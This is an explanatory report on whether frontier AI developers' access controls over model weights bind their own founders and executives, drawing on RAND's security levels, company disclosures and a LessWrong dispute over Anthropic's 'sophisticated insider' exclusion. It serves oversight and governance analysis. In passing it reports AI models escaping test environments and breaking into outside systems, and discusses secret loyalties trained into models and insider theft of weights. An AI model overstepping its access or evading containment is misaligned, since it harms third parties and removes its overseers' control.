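# Do AI Companies' Access Controls Bind Their Own Founders and Chief Executives?

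## What are access controls at an AI company, and what would it mean for them to bind its leaders?

Access controls are the rules and technical mechanisms that determine who may see, use, copy or change an organization's systems and data. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, use them to protect a few assets that could do great harm if misused. Several developers have published descriptions of their controls, which typically combine two-person approval, narrow permissions, logs of sensitive actions and a program to catch employees who misuse their positions.

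A company's senior leadership, meaning its founders, its chief executive and a few other executives, can approve exceptions to those controls, appoint the heads of security and rewrite the policy. An outsider who learns that no engineer acting alone can copy a model may still want to know whether the chief executive can.

### What the controls protect

The asset that draws the most attention is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND (2024), an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts for its study *Securing AI Model Weights* and explained why someone would steal the weights. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the short pieces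 of text that a model processes. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had already leaked irretrievably.

A helpful-only model can be dangerous even if nobody steals it. This is an internal version without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, and researchers use it to measure the model's full capabilities. A malicious insider could use such a system for a massive cyberattack, according to Transformer's July 2026 news article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The article followed an incident in which OpenAI models running without guardrails escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, though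 nobody had told them to. The incident gives some idea of what a person with access to such a model and a target in mind could do.

Training code and data also need protection because altering them alters the model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, are chiefly concerned with secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into a model to serve a particular person or group. Outsiders can plant poisoned text on the public web and hope that a developer collects it. The later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves, uses mostly private data, so an attacker generally needs inside access to tamper with it. An attacker with that access can also study the company's data filters and write examples that get past them. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models cannot scheme on someone's behalf but may be able to in the near future.

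Research ideas are the hardest of these assets to restrict. A later RAND report on algorithmic insights notes that they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers. Former OpenAI staff said in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated news report from 2026, that anyone who could read the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls.

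Someone who works at the company is already past most of its defenses. NDTV also reports that in January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material on behalf of China. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the court filing, he had also used an employee AI tool to look up executives' dealings with Saudi Arabia. Neither man is said to have needed to hack his way in, though the OpenAI case is still only an accusation.

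### The main kinds of control

Least privilege is the principle that each person gets only the access their current task requires, and loses it when the task ends. RAND's study applies this principle with numerical caps at SL3, the third of its five security levels and the lowest designed to stop insiders as well as organized criminals. At that level, no more than 100 people may run their own code against the weights under a limit on output, no more than 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

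Two-party authorization means that one person cannot complete a sensitive action until a second person approves it. A rule that requires more approvals is usually called multi-party authorization. At SL3, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. RAND allows no way around this requirement, including the usual loopholes: a "force submit" button, a route to the files outside the standard tools, and a known software flaw.

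Change management applies the same caution to every kind of change. One person proposes a change, another reviews it, and the company records the decision before the change takes effect. Banerjee and Aarne want this process to cover training data, the filters that screen the data, and model releases. Under their proposal, an independent check before each release confirms that the model is the one the approvers saw. The check compares hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file, which won't match if anyone has swapped the model.

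Tamper-resistant logging keeps a record that the people it covers cannot rewrite. RAND asks for a "write-but-no-edit" system, where entries can be added but not removed. At RAND's fourth level, hardware also protects the logs, so that controlling the software is not enough to falsify them.

An insider-risk program combines these tools with human judgment to deter, detect and respond to harm by people with authorized access. It includes training, monitoring, ways to report concerns about a colleague, and investigations. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the usual American definition, from the government's National Insider Threat Task Force, in which an insider uses authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly," to do harm. The definition therefore covers carelessness as well as deliberate harm.

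### One request, from the asking to the log entry

Suppose an engineer at a fictional company has to copy a model to a new data center. Most of the details that follow come from RAND's SL3 benchmark, which is a set of recommendations, so real companies may do less or do things differently.

The engineer files a request stating the model, the destination and the reason. The system checks that she is among the 20 or fewer people who can make copies and that her permission is still current, since nobody holds access indefinitely at SL3. She proves her identity with a hardware key, a small physical device, so a thief would need more than her password.

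Several people must now approve, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, who heads the company's security staff. Their approval covers only this copy, so another one next month would need a new request. Security staff review the request before anything runs, which may take a long time. The transfer then moves the weights, in encrypted form, to a location governed by the same access system. The logging system records her name, the approvers, the time and the destination in an entry she cannot edit. Automated tools scan for unusual activity, such as a surge in outgoing data, and staff check a sample of the activity by hand.

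If she had only wanted to experiment on the model, she would have used a more restricted channel. RAND suggests, among other measures, a quota of one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, a single researcher would need more than 80 years to copy out a one-terabyte model, although RAND warns that a thief might get a useful compressed or partial copy much sooner.

The procedure enforces decisions that somebody made earlier about who belongs among the 20, which executive gives approval, and who reads the log. It provides no check on whether those decisions were sound.

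### Why "unauthorized" depends on who authorizes

In security documents, companies generally promise to prevent unauthorized access. Access is authorized if someone with the power to grant permission has granted it. An engineer who opens a file without permission has gained unauthorized access, but if her manager grants permission first, the same act is authorized. The person at the top of the chain, who decides who gets permission, can grant it to herself or have a subordinate grant it, and the system will record her access as authorized. A company could therefore keep the literal terms of its promise even if its chief executive took the model weights for herself.

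The wording of real assurances leaves room for leaders to approve their own access. In a document on security for its OpenAI for Countries program, OpenAI writes that no individual or entity will gain access to its systems, intellectual property or models "without our direct approval." That is a meaningful commitment against spies and curious staff, but "our" refers to the company, whose leaders can give approval on its behalf.

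RAND's catalogue of attacks includes this problem under the name "Organizationally Approved Access". The category covers attacks that proceed with the known cooperation of some or all of an organization's executive leaders, who may accept payment to hand over sensitive material, often covertly. RAND's example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used to monitor internet traffic under court authorization. It is a weak example because it involved lawful compulsion, not executives selling secrets. The category still matters because it is in tension with RAND's own remedy for copying, which includes an executive's signature among its safeguards.

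The law does not settle the point either. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, but as far as they know, no court has tested that law against employees who subvert a model through legitimate access.

It is hard to call a leader's access "unauthorized" when the leader controls authorization, but there are two ways around this. One is to use a definition that doesn't depend on authorization alone. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications," so a loyalty that a chief executive secretly had built into a model would violate the definition even if every internal approval was in order. The other is to find an authorizer above the leader. Pistillo and colleagues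 mention Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco who had legitimate administrative access to the city's network and denied others administrative control over parts of it. His access was authorized, but the city could still treat his conduct as misuse because he answered to the city. A chief executive normally answers to a board of directors, and everyone answers to the law, so a leader's access can be unauthorized, but only by the standard of someone the leader does not command.

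### Four tests of whether a control binds a leader

An access control binds a leader to the extent that she cannot get past it without the consent, or at least the knowledge, of someone she has no authority over. There are four tests of this, covering scope, override, amendment and verification, and a control can pass one and fail another.

Whether an access rule covers a company's leaders depends on its wording. A rule may apply to "engineers," "employees," "all personnel" or "anyone," and a founder who sits on the board and draws no salary may not be an employee. For example, if a company's policy read, "Research staff must obtain a second approval before opening model weights," it would not cover a founder who has not done research for years but still has a working account from the company's early days. "All personnel," however, would ordinarily include the chief executive. If a document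 never mentions executives, that shows only that the company disclosed nothing specific about them.

A rule that covers leaders on paper may not bind them in practice if they can override it. An override uses rank or special permission to get past a control, without breaking into anything. A leader may have this power personally, through an administrator's account or an emergency procedure, or may exercise it by giving an order. For example, a chief executive with no access to the weights could tell two subordinates, each with a valid permission, to make a copy for her and approve each other's requests. The log would show their two names and a complete set of approvals. RAND's ban on "force submit" prevents the personal kind of override but not such an order. Banerjee and Aarne assert that senior leaders often have override authority over security controls and can pass off unusual access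 as a business need. They say this about executives in general and give no example from an AI company, so it is a reason to check each company rather than a finding about any of them.

There are good reasons to keep an override, since someone may need to shut down a misbehaving model at night or recover a system after the people with the keys have left. RAND's highest security level, SL5, gives up some of that convenience through an "irrecoverable key policy," which rules out any alternative way in. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

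A leader who can amend a control has no need to break it. Suppose a company requires three approvals before weights leave its network. On Monday the chief executive reduces the number to one, on Tuesday she approves a transfer, and on Friday she restores the old rule. Nobody has violated anything, and the policy on the company's website, which it updates once a year, never changes. If the amendment had needed the consent of someone outside her command, she would have had to persuade that person. If it had needed only notice, she could have gone ahead, but others would have had the chance to object. A company may require two engineers to review a single line of code but let one executive change the policy that requires the review.

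Verification concerns whether anyone outside the leader's chain of command would find out about misuse. Tamper-resistant logs preserve the evidence but don't ensure that an independent person reads it. Suppose a founder spends six weeks of evenings using a helpful-only model to plan a campaign against a political opponent. Every session is logged, but the alerts go to the head of security, who reports to the founder and assumes there must be a reason. Banerjee and Aarne raise a similar worry, noting that executives may influence internal reviews.

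Outsiders currently have little means of filling that gap. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires the largest developers to report to the state on the risks of using their models internally, but according to Transformer, the reports are private and the law sets no minimum for their contents. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which works on AI legislation, told Transformer that "there's no way to know from the outside." He was speaking of companies' safety practices in general, and a leader's private use of a model would be even harder to see.

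## Do the published descriptions of these controls mention founders or executives?

The published descriptions mostly do not mention founders or executives. When Anthropic and OpenAI explain how someone gets access to a model's weights, they refer to "employees," "personnel," "users" or "researchers and developers." Some of these terms probably include a chief executive. Executives appear by title in only a few places, where they propose policy changes or make decisions about safeguards. Neither company says in its main account of weight security whether its leaders follow the same procedure as everyone else.

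### Whom the rules cover

Anthropic has the broadest wording. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protections in its published policy on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The tier is designed for models that might significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons such as biological or chemical ones. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the release, describes a two-party control for "any employee needing access to model weights." The employee must prove her identity with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

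A chief executive on the payroll is ordinarily an employee, so the rule, read literally, covers Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as fully as it covers a new hire. No other phrase in these documents suggests more strongly that the rules cover leaders. But the rule describes people who ask for access, and someone whose account already had access by an older route would not need to ask. Anthropic also describes the second party's part as "peer review." A chief executive has no peers at the company, and the report does not specify whether the second party would be another executive, a director or a junior engineer.

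The phrase also omits contractors and directors. But a group left out of one sentence isn't necessarily exempt, because elsewhere in the report Anthropic requires outside partners that host its models to run equivalent controls, including audit logging and protections against insiders. In the shorter public announcement, Anthropic calls the control "two-party authorization for model weight access" and doesn't say whom it covers. A rule about the weights could be stronger than a rule about employees, since it would apply to founders whether or not they count as employees. But the announcement's wording is a six-word item in a list of examples, which is too little to establish that the rule works this way.

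OpenAI's fullest account of its access controls is *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). It describes AccessManager, an internal service through which staff request permissions and "approvers as defined by policies" decide on them. Access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one person, and the permission lapses unless someone renews it. The heading limits the passage to "Researchers and Developers," and a chief executive may be neither, but the sentence about weights contains no such limit. A reader could therefore conclude either that the rule covers a chief executive or that it does not.

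OpenAI adds that access policies can be "stringent or flexible, tailored to the resource in question." On that description, strictness depends on the resource rather than the person requesting it. This is some evidence that the system was built without regard to rank, although a policy that names approvers can name senior people.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, defines its terms more carefully. Its passage on insider threats covers "Personnel (employees and contractors)," whom OpenAI screens and trains. That definition includes an executive with an employment contract but would exclude a founder who kept only a board seat. However, the definition applies to screening and training. The framework lists the protections for the weights themselves, such as encryption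 and multi-party approval, without mentioning any people.

By 2026 both companies were writing more about accounts and models than about staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that, among other changes, Anthropic is reducing the number of "human and automated accounts" that can reach model weights or customer data. Accounts are more useful than job titles for judging leaders' access, because each account either has the permission or lacks it, whoever owns it. A serious effort to reduce access should remove an executive's unneeded permission early, but a falling total would not show whether that had happened.

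OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, "OpenAI employees use models for practical work." That sentence describes how people use the models but doesn't restrict who may use them. OpenAI also says it monitors frontier models in "all internal deployments that use tools." On the plain meaning of those words, the monitoring would cover a chief executive who set an internal model to work with access to files and the web, because it applies to the model.

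However, OpenAI's monitoring of internal use concentrates on attempts to bypass security limits, data leaks and the sending of sensitive information to unauthorized destinations, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. This monitoring would not obviously detect a leader's private campaign against a political opponent if it were planned entirely on the company's own network.

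Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, dates from April 17, 2026, and was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). For models that reach certain danger thresholds in weapons, hacking and manipulation, version 3.1 raises the recommended security to a level that Google's change log ties to protection "against non-state actors and insider threats." An insider can hold any rank, so the phrase could include founders and executives, but it doesn't show that anyone had them in mind. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on its newest flagship model, has a chapter on mitigations with headings for training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, control of AI systems and trusted access. None of the headings concerns staff access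 to model weights, though the text under them may cover it.

The descriptions published by Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers each have to be read separately. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, identifies features that several developers' policies share, including accountability and a process for updates, but METR cautions that each policy is unique. The accountability element concerns oversight of how a company carries out its policy, not who may access the model weights. Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording therefore doesn't show whether xAI's rules, for example, cover Elon Musk.

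### Exceptions, emergencies and logs

If a company did exempt its leaders, the exemption would probably appear in its records as an exception to a control or as an emergency procedure. Both companies acknowledge that exceptions exist. Anthropic's plans include "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better metrics for the "timely resolution" of exceptions. In ordinary security work, an exception is a recorded permission for a system or team to miss a requirement temporarily; for example, an old server may not yet accept hardware keys. Timely resolution fits that meaning much better than it fits a standing privilege for a founder. The mention of "bypasses" is more concerning, and the report does not give their number or identify who can use them.

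OpenAI openly defends exceptions in its post, writing that research sometimes requires quick changes to infrastructure and that in some cases it is "vital" to allow exceptions "with appropriate compensating controls." These are substitute safeguards, such as closer monitoring of a machine that the company cannot isolate. The stated reason for exceptions is the needs of research rather than seniority, but the post sets no limit on who may receive one. A chief executive could present her own request as urgent research as easily as anyone else, perhaps more easily.

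Neither company mentions emergency access to the weights in these accounts. Engineers often call this "break-glass" access, meaning an account or procedure that lets someone in immediately when the normal approval process fails. Organizations that run large computing systems commonly have one, so the companies probably left it out because they are cautious about publishing it. The emergency power that OpenAI has described in detail is for stopping work. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's "Control Room" system can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Whoever holds that power can halt other people's work but cannot use it to open or copy a model.

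Logs matter here because an executive's unusual request would often go through administrators, who run the systems and can change permissions on them. Anthropic reports central logging of security events, automated alerts for suspicious activity, and monitoring of access to the weights, which it calls a key task. OpenAI's framework lists "detailed logging" among the protections for unreleased weights. Neither company says that it records administrators' actions separately or sends those records to a different reader.

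OpenAI writes in the framework that where people reach a model's parameters through an interface instead of through the files, the provisioning of access "may be monitored and logged." Provisioning is the step that gives someone access, and if that person were an executive, it is the event an outsider would most want to see in a log. "May" could be a legal habit, or it could mean that the company logs some grants of access and not others. OpenAI's 2024 post is similarly loose in its summary of weight protections, which opens with "These measures may include," although the company states earlier in the post, without qualification, that access to the weights requires multi-party approval.

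OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company has reconfigured its research environment partly to reduce "standing privileges," which are permissions that stay in force without renewal. A founder's forgotten account would be a clear example. However, the post is about securing research systems against capable models, and OpenAI does not state whose privileges it cut.

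The same post gives specific figures for how OpenAI monitors its models, but no comparable figures for what happens when a person opens the weights. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring finds something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do.

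### The wording side by side

The documents do mention executives as decision-makers. OpenAI lets "executive leadership," among others, propose updates to its Frontier Governance Framework, and under its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders "can approve or reject" expert recommendations on safeguards. This is natural enough, since the documents are partly meant to assign decisions, but they don't explain how the controls apply to the leaders themselves.

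In the table, "none" means that the text contains no such mention. A dash leaves the point open and should not count as silence.

| Document | Words for those covered | Senior leaders | Exceptions or emergency access | Logs of administrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 announcement, May 2025 | No one named; "two-party authorization for model weight access" | None | None | None |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report, May 2025 | "any employee needing access to model weights" | None in the main text | "exceptions and bypasses," holders unnamed; no emergency access | Security events in general |
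| Anthropic, security post, August 2026 | "human and automated accounts," in ITPro's words | — | — | — |
| OpenAI, research infrastructure post, June 2024 | "Researchers and Developers"; "users"; "authorized personnel" | None | Exceptions "with appropriate compensating controls"; no emergency access | None; detection details withheld |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Personnel (employees and contractors)"; "authorized personnel" | As proposers of updates | None | "detailed logging" for weights, administrators not singled out |
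| OpenAI, post on pacing development, August 2026 | No one named; "standing privileges" | None | None | Security logs in general |
| OpenAI, frontier risk post, November 2026 | "OpenAI employees," as users of models | — | — | — |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, as Rijo reports it | "insider threats" | — | — | — |

### What leaders have said about their own access

No chief executive or head of security is known to have said publicly whether the chief executive can access the weights. One of them may have, since the leaders of these companies give many interviews. OpenAI and Anthropic don't answer the question in the accounts of weight security discussed above.

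The nearest evidence concerns involvement in security decisions rather than access to models. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), OpenAI employees told the *New York Times* that Greg Brockman, the company's president and one of its founders, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security. They said Sam Altman, the chief executive, is not closely involved. Their account doesn't establish whether Altman or Brockman can access the model weights. Altman may never have had access, or he may have an old permission that nobody has thought to withdraw. Making daily security decisions would give Brockman influence over the controls, but it wouldn't show that his own account can open a model.

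When reporters asked about employees' complaints, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in a program that protects against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV and the *Indian Express*. Her reported reply did not mention founders or executives, and "insiders", as in Google's change log, could include or exclude them.

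A useful statement could be short. A company could write that no executive has standing access to the weights, that executives who ask for access go through the ordinary procedure, and that it notifies the board's security committee whenever one asks. Even the first commitment alone would help, because it would rule out the simplest case, in which a leader opens the model herself. It would not rule out the harder case, in which she tells someone else to do it.

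### Why a company might say nothing

Secrecy explains only part of the gap. OpenAI writes that the details of its detection systems are "intentionally withheld," since a thief who knew what set off an alarm would avoid it. Publishing a list of executives with access would be worse, because it would tell spies whose phones to steal. Anthropic's report includes the theft of employees' devices and the coercion of employees among the attacks the company plans for. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from a sentence stating that the rules apply to all staff, including the chief executive, and both companies publish far more revealing facts about their defenses.

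A second innocent explanation is that the companies wrote rules for everyone and saw no reason to list the people at the top. Anthropic says it uses two-party control to make the compromise of "any one user account" less likely to expose the weights, which supports this reading. That reasoning applies especially to a chief executive's account, because it would be an attractive target for hackers. A competent security team would want the second approval on that account even if it trusted the chief executive completely, and might think this too obvious to write down.

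Brevity may also explain the omission. Anthropic put in place more than 100 new controls for ASL-3 but describes only four at any length, summarizing the rest partly "for reasons of space." OpenAI calls the security list in its framework non-exhaustive. The published descriptions are also vague about much more than leaders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay by attacksurfaceai on security for the models that companies use internally, complains that details of the extra measures for riskier models are "either vague or missing entirely." The essay discusses insider threats at some length, including the possibility that a model itself becomes one, but it does not discuss executives either. If a critic of the companies can leave out executives without meaning to protect them, a company can too.

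OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in the second half of 2026 also focused on containing models, because they responded to models that broke out of test environments. Outside scrutiny has also focused on models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors who will work partly inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims about whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Nobody has asked Apollo to check which people can access the weights.

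The worrying explanation is that leaders can bypass the controls and the company would prefer not to admit it. This could happen without a plot if a founder had kept administrator rights and the security staff knew but did not want to raise it with the person who approves their budget. Reporting on OpenAI gives some reason to think that such a conversation would be awkward. According to Frenkel and colleagues, two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. Asking executives to give up their own access would take more courage than asking them for closer monitoring of models. Still, none of the reporting alleges that OpenAI's leaders have special access to the weights.

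### What the silence can prove

Silence is evidence of an exemption only to the extent that a company without one would have spoken up. A rough calculation makes the point. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that there is a 30% chance that a given company exempts its leaders. A company with an exemption would almost certainly not advertise it, so give silence a probability of 99% in that case. A company that holds its leaders to the rules would usually stay silent too, for the innocent reasons above, so give silence 90% there. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

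0.30 × 0.99 ÷ (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.32.

A company's silence about its leaders should raise the outsider's suspicion that they aren't bound only slightly, from 30% to 32%. The numbers are invented, but the small size of the increase doesn't depend much on the starting figure. It depends on the assumption that 90% of companies that bind their leaders don't say so. If half of those companies said so, the same silence would raise the suspicion from 30% to about 46%.

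A second document that doesn't mention founders or executives also adds little evidence when it comes from the same company as the first. Anthropic's announcement summarizes the same program as its report, and OpenAI's posts all reflect one company's disclosure habits. A company's failure to answer a direct question would be stronger evidence. So would a document that sorted staff by rank or access but left out the people at the top, because writing it would have required thinking about them. Anthropic's treatment of insiders does sort them by access, so it needs a closer reading than anything in the table.

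The published descriptions don't mention founders or executives, so the public has no specific promise about them to hold these companies to. If OpenAI gave Altman sole access to the weights, that would conflict with its 2024 statement that such access requires multi-party approval, but OpenAI could answer that the same post allows exceptions. Anthropic would find a similar decision harder to explain because its description uses the phrase "any employee," though it too has acknowledged exceptions. Either company could rule out that answer by adding a sentence that names the chief executive, which would require no change in practice if the rule already applied to that person.

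A published statement that a control covers executives would not prove that it does so in practice. *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI researchers often changed some internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. Those tools may lie outside the systems for which OpenAI has promised multi-party review, so the claim does not contradict the company's published account. But it shows how much of a company's daily work a carefully worded control can leave uncovered. An executive's account could also be left uncovered, whether or not a policy mentions it.

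## What does Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders" imply for executives?

The exclusion implies that Anthropic did not promise to stop an executive who could ask for access to the model weights, but not that such an executive could skip the procedure for asking. Anthropic added the exclusion to a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the document that sets out its safety levels, in May 2025 and dropped the footnote when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The footnote never mentioned executives, so its meaning for them depends on how the definitions are read.

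### The footnote before and after May 14, 2025

The footnote qualified the ASL-3 Security Standard, which required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The standard listed the attackers it covered, including criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees," and the footnote was attached to the employees. Version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), committed the company to mitigating "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," which roughly means staff whom a government has recruited or coerced.

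Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on May 14, about a week before the company released its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic now promised robust controls against "basic insider risk" but excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders. A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights," while a sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems.

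"Sophisticated" therefore refers to an insider's access rather than their skill. An office manager with a forgotten login to a relevant server is a sophisticated insider, while a skilled hacker in the sales department who has no way to request access is a basic one.

The 2024 exclusion didn't apply to an executive acting for her own ends, because no government had compromised her, although Anthropic could have pointed out that "most" insider risk does not mean all of it. The 2025 exclusion applies to her if she has access or can request it.

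Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog, which covers the two kinds of model that required ASL-3 security. The first kind could help people with basic training make weapons. Anthropic argued that the danger there comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) is more likely to cause than theft, and that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft does not significantly affect the risk. The second kind could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. There, Anthropic mainly feared that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment a "minor revision."

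This reasoning doesn't address a leader who wants to use a model to gain power, a danger the policy's thresholds didn't cover. The argument about weapons also has a weak point, because one insider who published the weights would give everybody an unguarded model. Having few insiders makes such a leak less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it would do.

### The dispute over cloud companies' executives

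In November 2025, people on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued about the definition. The argument concerned executives at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's Claude models, not Anthropic's own leaders. However, an Anthropic employee who works on the policy explained there how he understood the definition.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, pointed out that the standard covered corporate espionage teams. Claude was available in so many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds that its weights had to be in many ordinary data centers, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered its own espionage team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and, with the executive's backing, could alter entry logs or redirect traffic to another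 machine. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, and concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy.

He did not call this reckless, and guessed about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. His main concern was whether the policy's commitments meant anything.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied publicly that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models and had made no exceptions for cloud partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later told him briefly that the May 14 amendment addressed his concerns. The two answers are compatible, but the first is about where the protections apply, while the amendment limits whom they have to stop.

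Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also replied that the amendment had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He doubted that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable. At this level of capability, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that kept out most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorized access, citing the US cybersecurity agency's definition.

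Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, and they had all taken "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. With no published count to rely on, he estimated that Karnofsky's reading would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, whereas he and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky, who had no published count either, disputed the larger figure. He didn't think that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and he expected Anthropic's own people to outnumber the partners' among those who fit the definition.

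The size of the group matters because Anthropic had justified the exclusion partly by saying that few employees could steal a model. Suppose each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft among N people is then 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N, which is about 0.7% for 75 people and 22% for 2,500. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but the comparison shows that Anthropic's argument might hold for Habryka's group and fail for the one he attributed to Karnofsky. The changelog's use of the word "employees" also supports Habryka's view that the exclusion was about Anthropic's staff.

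Habryka then pointed out that the footnote refers to "access to systems that process model weights," which is broader than access to the weights. An executive responsible for a data center has some access to the machines in it, even if Anthropic has never authorized her to access a model. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, and said that he had asked around but still did not know why Anthropic had worded the footnote as it did. He now counted partners' staff who had physical access to the machines, but no authorization, among the attackers the standard covered. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but added that this was not his call. Habryka still believed that Anthropic was in violation, and the discussion ended without agreement.

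Someone else in the discussion raised Amazon's Nitro System, hardware that Amazon designed so that none of its staff, however privileged, can read customers' data. Someone replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often found ways to break it. If Nitro works as Amazon claims, its protection doesn't depend on rank, because there is no master account for a senior person to demand. Anthropic's footnote, by contrast, classifies people by the access they have or can ask for.

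### What the definition means for Anthropic's own leaders

The LessWrong exchange did not settle whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a sophisticated insider. Karnofsky's understanding and the literal wording give the same answer for most people who might work at the company but a different answer for one group.

| An Anthropic executive who | Does the promise to stop insiders cover her, if "sophisticated" means having authorized access? | Does it cover her on the literal wording? |
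|---|---|---|
| has standing access to the weights | No | No |
| has a temporary permission today | No | No |
| has no access but can request it | Yes | No |
| has no access and cannot request it | Yes | Yes |

A chief executive who doesn't work with the weights herself most likely belongs in one of the last two rows. If Karnofsky's understanding is right, she is a basic insider until somebody gives her access, so Anthropic promises robust controls against her until then. On the literal wording, Anthropic makes no such promise if she can ask for access, even if she has never asked.

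The phrase "can request" is therefore decisive, and it probably describes most of the people the exclusion covers. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to replace "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" with temporary permissions, much like those in its later ASL-3 report. If the company carried out those plans, hardly anybody would have standing access, and almost everyone in the excluded group would be there because they could request a temporary permission.

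The footnote's phrase about people who can "request" access is more sensibly read as covering those whose jobs make them eligible to ask than everyone able to fill in a form. Anthropic's ASL-3 report describes the request procedure as applying to "any employee needing access." If that meant any employee could "request" access in the footnote's sense, there would be no basic insiders left, and the promise to control them would apply to no one. Anthropic has not disclosed whether its permission system makes the chief executive eligible.

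The principle of least privilege suggests that a chief executive should not be eligible for access to a model's files, since running a company rarely requires opening them. In that case she would be a basic insider. But if she asked the security team to make her eligible and they agreed, she could become a sophisticated insider the same day, and Anthropic's promise would no longer cover her. A junior engineer could be reclassified the same way, but the chief executive would be asking people who work for her, and the engineer would not.

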